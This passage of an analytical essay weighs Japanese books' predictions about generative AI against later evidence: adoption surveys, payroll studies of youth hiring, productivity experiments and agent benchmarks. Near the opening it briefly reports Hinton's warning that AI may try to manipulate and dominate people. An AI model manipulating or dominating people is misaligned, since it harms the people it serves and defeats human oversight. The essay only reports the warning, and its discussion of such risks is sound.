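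By then, Imai expects AI agents to handle most of a company's office and management work. He thinks people will have more free time but will also face competition and unemployment. He also lists well-known figures' forecasts for AGI, which range from 2026 at the earliest (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) to five to twenty years away (Hinton). He quotes Hinton's warning that AI may eventually try to manipulate and dominate people, but proposes no policy to prevent it. Most of the slides are about opportunities, including a chance for Japan to catch up by building on open models such as DeepSeek's.

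### Where the three disagree

Gentosha and Imai disagree about jobs. The publisher treats fear of job loss as stirred up by the media, while Imai expects AI to take over most work done entirely on computers. If he is right, knowing how to use AI will become less valuable, because getting a good report out of a chatbot one prompt at a time takes some skill, but handing a month-long project to an agent that plans the work itself takes much less. The advantage would then shift to whoever owns the agents or decides what they should do.

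Sato and Imai disagree about mistakes. Sato treats them as a natural result of the way LLMs work, whereas Imai thinks that larger models with more time to reason will solve most problems of intelligence. Even if Imai is right, Sato's warning that users should not trust whoever runs the AI would still apply. As mistakes become rarer, people have less reason to check the answers, and an advertiser or a government could then influence them more easily.

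Shimizu's dividing line between people still appears in Gijutsu-Hyoronsha's 2026 guide, which describes a "generative AI gap" between skilled users and everyone else. Its author expects that within a few years companies will hire only people who can use AI well. He or she also says that AI multiplies a person's ability rather than adding to it, so someone with no ability gains nothing. If so, AI would widen existing gaps. If it doubled everyone's output, people who produced 10 and 20 units would produce 20 and 40, and the difference between them would grow from 10 to 20.

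*The Uncertainty That Technological Progress Brings to Workers* reports that most earlier research found workers in the middle and below gained more from AI than those at the top. The article nevertheless hypothesizes that the best workers can gain the most, using drug discovery and the board game shogi as examples. Experts in both fields are unusually far ahead of everyone else. In routine office work, where a beginner can copy most of what an expert does, AI could just as well narrow the gap.

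## What the evidence since 2023 shows about its predictions

When Gentosha announced an age in which all hundred million Japanese use AI, only about one adult in eleven had tried generative AI, according to a survey by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry has repeated the survey every year since, and the share has risen very quickly. Gentosha also claimed that the media exaggerate the danger to jobs and that people who understand AI will gain from it. These claims are harder to test, but economists now have several years of payroll records and a few good experiments.

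### How many people in Japan use AI

The ministry publishes its surveys in an annual white paper. In July 2023, the minister's preface to that year's edition mentioned generative AI mainly as a subject for international rules, and the first figures on its use followed in 2024. The table below comes from the ministry's *White Paper on Information and Communications* (2026) and its chapter on companies. It counts people as users if they have tried any generative AI service at least once, and firms if they use one in at least one task.

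| | People, fiscal 2023 | People, fiscal 2024 | People, fiscal 2025 | Firms, fiscal 2024 | Firms, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% | 55.2% | 86.4% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 98.1% |

In fiscal 2023, 46.8% of Japanese firms used generative AI, compared with 84.7% of American and 72.7% of German firms, according to Jiji Press's *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024) ("47% of Firms Use Generative AI, Behind the West").

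The jump to 58.8% is partly an effect of the survey's design. The ministry added 15- to 19-year-olds in the latest round, and 91.7% of them had used generative AI. Among people aged 20 and over, the group in the earlier surveys, the figure was 52.2%, still almost double the year before. The ministry also surveyed 206 people from each age group, so teenagers count as much as people in their forties, although their group spans five years instead of ten. Giving the teenagers half the weight lowers the total to about 56%. Japan has roughly 80 million people between 15 and 69, so about 45 million would have tried generative AI at least once.

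Even this is probably too high, because the ministry recruited its respondents from an online panel. Nomura Research Institute, which delivers its questionnaires to people's homes, surveyed 10,000 people in August 2024 and found that only 9% had used generative AI, according to the science news site Keguan Japan (2025). The ministry's figure for that fiscal year was three times as high. A Cabinet Office commission on consumer affairs got a similar result to the ministry's in February 2026, but its survey was also online. It screened 30,001 people, including some over 70, and put use at 55% of those aged 10 and over, according to *10代中心55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026) ("Users Surge to 55%, Led by Teenagers").

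Having tried a chatbot once is also weak evidence of living in an age of AI. Of the people in the ministry's survey who had used generative AI, about 30% used it almost every day and another 35.5% at least once a week. About 38% of all respondents therefore used it at least weekly, including 18% who used it almost every day. Most users used text generators. Only 16.3% of all respondents had ever used an image or video generator, the other half of the technology described in Gentosha's cover copy for the book.

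The result that best supports a book like Shimizu's is that 38.8% of people in Japan who don't use text generators said they didn't know how, about twice the share in the United States (18.5%) or Germany (16.5%). Slightly more, 42.4%, said they had no need for one in their life or work. A short introduction could help the first group and might persuade some of the second.

The figure for firms needs even more caution. The ministry surveyed managers at 515 Japanese companies, and included only companies that had at least ten employees and had already started to digitalise their work. More than two-thirds of the companies surveyed were large, whereas nearly all Japanese companies are small or medium-sized. Among firms that had not banned generative AI, 45.6% of the smaller companies had no organised effort to change their work with it, compared with 18.1% of the large ones.

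Gentosha's slogan was false in 2023 and is still false if it means everybody, though it was right about the direction. It may come true for people under 30 fairly soon. To find out how close the whole country is, the ministry would have to ask a random sample from the resident registers, including people over 70 and people who are rarely online, what they had used in the past week.

### Jobs

Economists call a job AI-exposed if current AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. If AI is taking jobs, employment in exposed occupations should fall behind employment in less exposed ones.

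The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same set of firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could help with each task.

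They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The difference arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

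Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise this as a 19% shortfall, measured against the number of young people exposed jobs would employ if they had grown as fast as less exposed jobs. Suppose that each group of jobs employed 100,000 young people in 2022, and that the exposed group then fell to 89,000 while the less exposed group grew to 110,000. Exposed jobs would be 21,000, or 19%, short of the 110,000 they would have reached by keeping pace. But the number of young people in exposed jobs would have fallen by only 11,000, and the number in work overall by 1,000, from 200,000 to 199,000.

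The same 19% gap could appear without any jobs disappearing, if employment in exposed occupations stayed at 100,000 while employment in other occupations grew to about 123,000. Some of that growth may even come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. A relative gap measures how differently two groups of occupations have developed. It can't show how many jobs AI has destroyed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without AI.

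It is also disputed whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) called that diagnosis flawed when the headline figure was still 16%, from an earlier version of the paper. One rival explanation is the steep rise in American interest rates in 2022, which could have hit some office occupations harder than others. This explanation has become weaker because the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 on the same measure. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It occurs mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where AI assists them, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

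Other results weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Large firms and exposed occupations are also more common among ADP's clients than in the American economy as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that they can't yet say definitively what caused the gap. That seems right, though I would be surprised if AI had nothing to do with it.

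A French study reached a similar result with different data. In *Generative AI: The First Changes in the Labour Market Are Affecting Young People* (2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. According to the Banque de France, which published the study, firms were also ending fewer contracts, and those that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms.

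Hiring can fall while employment stays the same. For example, a firm of 100 people might lose ten each year and hire ten to replace them. If only five leave the next year, the firm needs to hire only five. It still has 100 employees, but hiring has halved, and five young people who would have got a job there have to look elsewhere.

French newspapers mostly reported the fall in hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gave the figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) reported it under a headline saying that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 such contracts a year. Employers never signed those contracts, so AI can't have destroyed them, and some of the people concerned presumably found other work. Gentosha complained about this kind of reporting.

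Some evidence from Canada weighs against blaming AI for the decline in youth hiring. A Statistics Canada study found that young people may be having a harder time getting hired, but that AI is not necessarily the reason, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy could explain a fall in both kinds of job, though AI could still have had a smaller additional effect.

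The pattern of weaker hiring without mass dismissals recurs elsewhere. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report found that firms had adjusted mainly by changing whom they hired. The French Treasury notes that some employers use AI as a cover for redundancies they would have made anyway, and that the total effect on employment cannot yet be determined. In May 2026, the Banque de France reported that surveyed manufacturing and service firms in the euro area tended to expect faster employment growth if they used AI more intensively. But Genre and Parpais (2026) found that French firms in a separate survey of about 7,000 companies expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

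None of these studies covers workers in Japan. The closest Japanese evidence is the ministry's survey of managers about AI's possible effects. Only 10.7% of Japanese managers thought AI could lead to a rethink of staffing, such as dismissals, transfers or changes in training, compared with 25.6% in the United States and 32.4% in China. Among the Japanese managers, 26.8% thought AI could relieve a shortage of staff. A country short of workers may well be able to absorb more automation than one short of jobs. But the survey recorded managers' expectations rather than changes in employment, and 15.9% also thought AI could leave employees without enough practical experience, which is a problem mainly for the young.

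Gentosha is therefore right about the more dramatic headlines, and right so far that AI has not caused mass unemployment. But if it means that nobody has reason to worry, it is wrong. In the United States, graduates looking for a first office job have more reason to worry than 45-year-old managers do.

Japan would be a good place to settle the question, because large companies there hire many graduates together each April. Researchers could compare April hiring at firms that adopted AI early and similar firms that adopted it late, then track whether the graduates found other work. If early adopters began hiring fewer people for jobs exposed to AI only after adopting it, and total employment among graduates also fell, it would be hard to call the fear an invention of the media.

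### Whether skill with AI decides who gains

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023) is the best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace. A software company gave its customer-support staff a tool, based on an early OpenAI model, that read their chats with customers and suggested replies. Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the economists could use data on 5,179 workers to compare those who had it with those still waiting.

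With the tool, workers resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled resolved 34% more, while the best hardly improved. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The tool had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it passed on some of what the best workers knew.

This is good news for beginners, but it doesn't support the claim that who benefits depends on understanding AI. The novices only had to accept or ignore the tool's suggestions. They didn't need to know how a language model works, or even how to write a prompt, because the tool's designers had that knowledge.

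METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by contrast, covers experienced workers. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their time by about 20%.

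The trial used tools from early 2025 that are long out of date, and sixteen people working on code they knew unusually well can't represent all programmers. The finding that they misjudged AI's effect on their own speed may stay relevant longer. If skilled programmers can't tell whether AI is speeding them up, an office worker who feels more efficient may not be.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with a small slowdown. The estimated savings were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial likely missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers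 up by then, but couldn't say by how much.

Neither study tested training, which is what a book provides. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, both groups with GPT-4 did much better work than the group without it, and the trained group did slightly better than the untrained one.

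The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. About 84% of consultants solved it without AI, about 70% with GPT-4 alone, and about 60% with GPT-4 and the introductory training. The training may have made people more confident in the tool without teaching them when to distrust it. Explaining why fluent answers can be false might have worked better than giving advice on prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

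Gentosha's promise of guaranteed gains goes well beyond this evidence. Genre and Parpais found that only 31% of French firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains by early 2026. In Japan, about 72% of managers at companies using it saw a benefit in writing minutes and emails, but for every other kind of work, fewer than half did. The claim that understanding generative AI helps is plausible, and an employer could easily test it by giving every employee the same AI tool, teaching a randomly chosen half how it works and where it fails, and comparing the two groups' finished work six months later.

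### Agents and the people who direct them

The result of such a trial might not last, because agents need much less guidance than the chatbots of 2023 did. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects from real freelance work, including design, video, architecture and data analysis. The professionals who originally did the projects took about 29 hours on each, on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the professional's.

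In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, succeeded on 41.3%. No one guided it through the projects with skilled prompting. Anthropic reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a client could roughly double the success rate by choosing a different model, which takes some information and perhaps more money but hardly any skill.

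This weakens the distinction between people who use AI and people who are used by it. A freelance designer may understand image generators very well and still lose a client who sends the brief to an agent instead. The client, who knows nothing about diffusion models, is now the one using AI. The designer can run agents too and sell the checked results, but only until clients can easily do the same.

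Judging the work still matters a great deal. At a success rate of 41.3%, about four of every ten projects a client orders will be good, and the client has to be able to tell which ones. Knowing what a good building plan looks like will probably help more with that than knowing how a model's attention mechanism works. The index leaves out work that depends on talking to clients or cooperating in a team, which takes up much of an office worker's day, so 41.3% is not the share of jobs that an agent can do.

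A better test would give the same agents and projects to two groups of clients, one trained in using AI and one not, and have judges rate the results without knowing who ordered them. If the trained group's lead shrank with each new generation of agents, the divide Gentosha described would be disappearing, while a steady lead would mean the book's advice still helped with newer tools than those it was written for.
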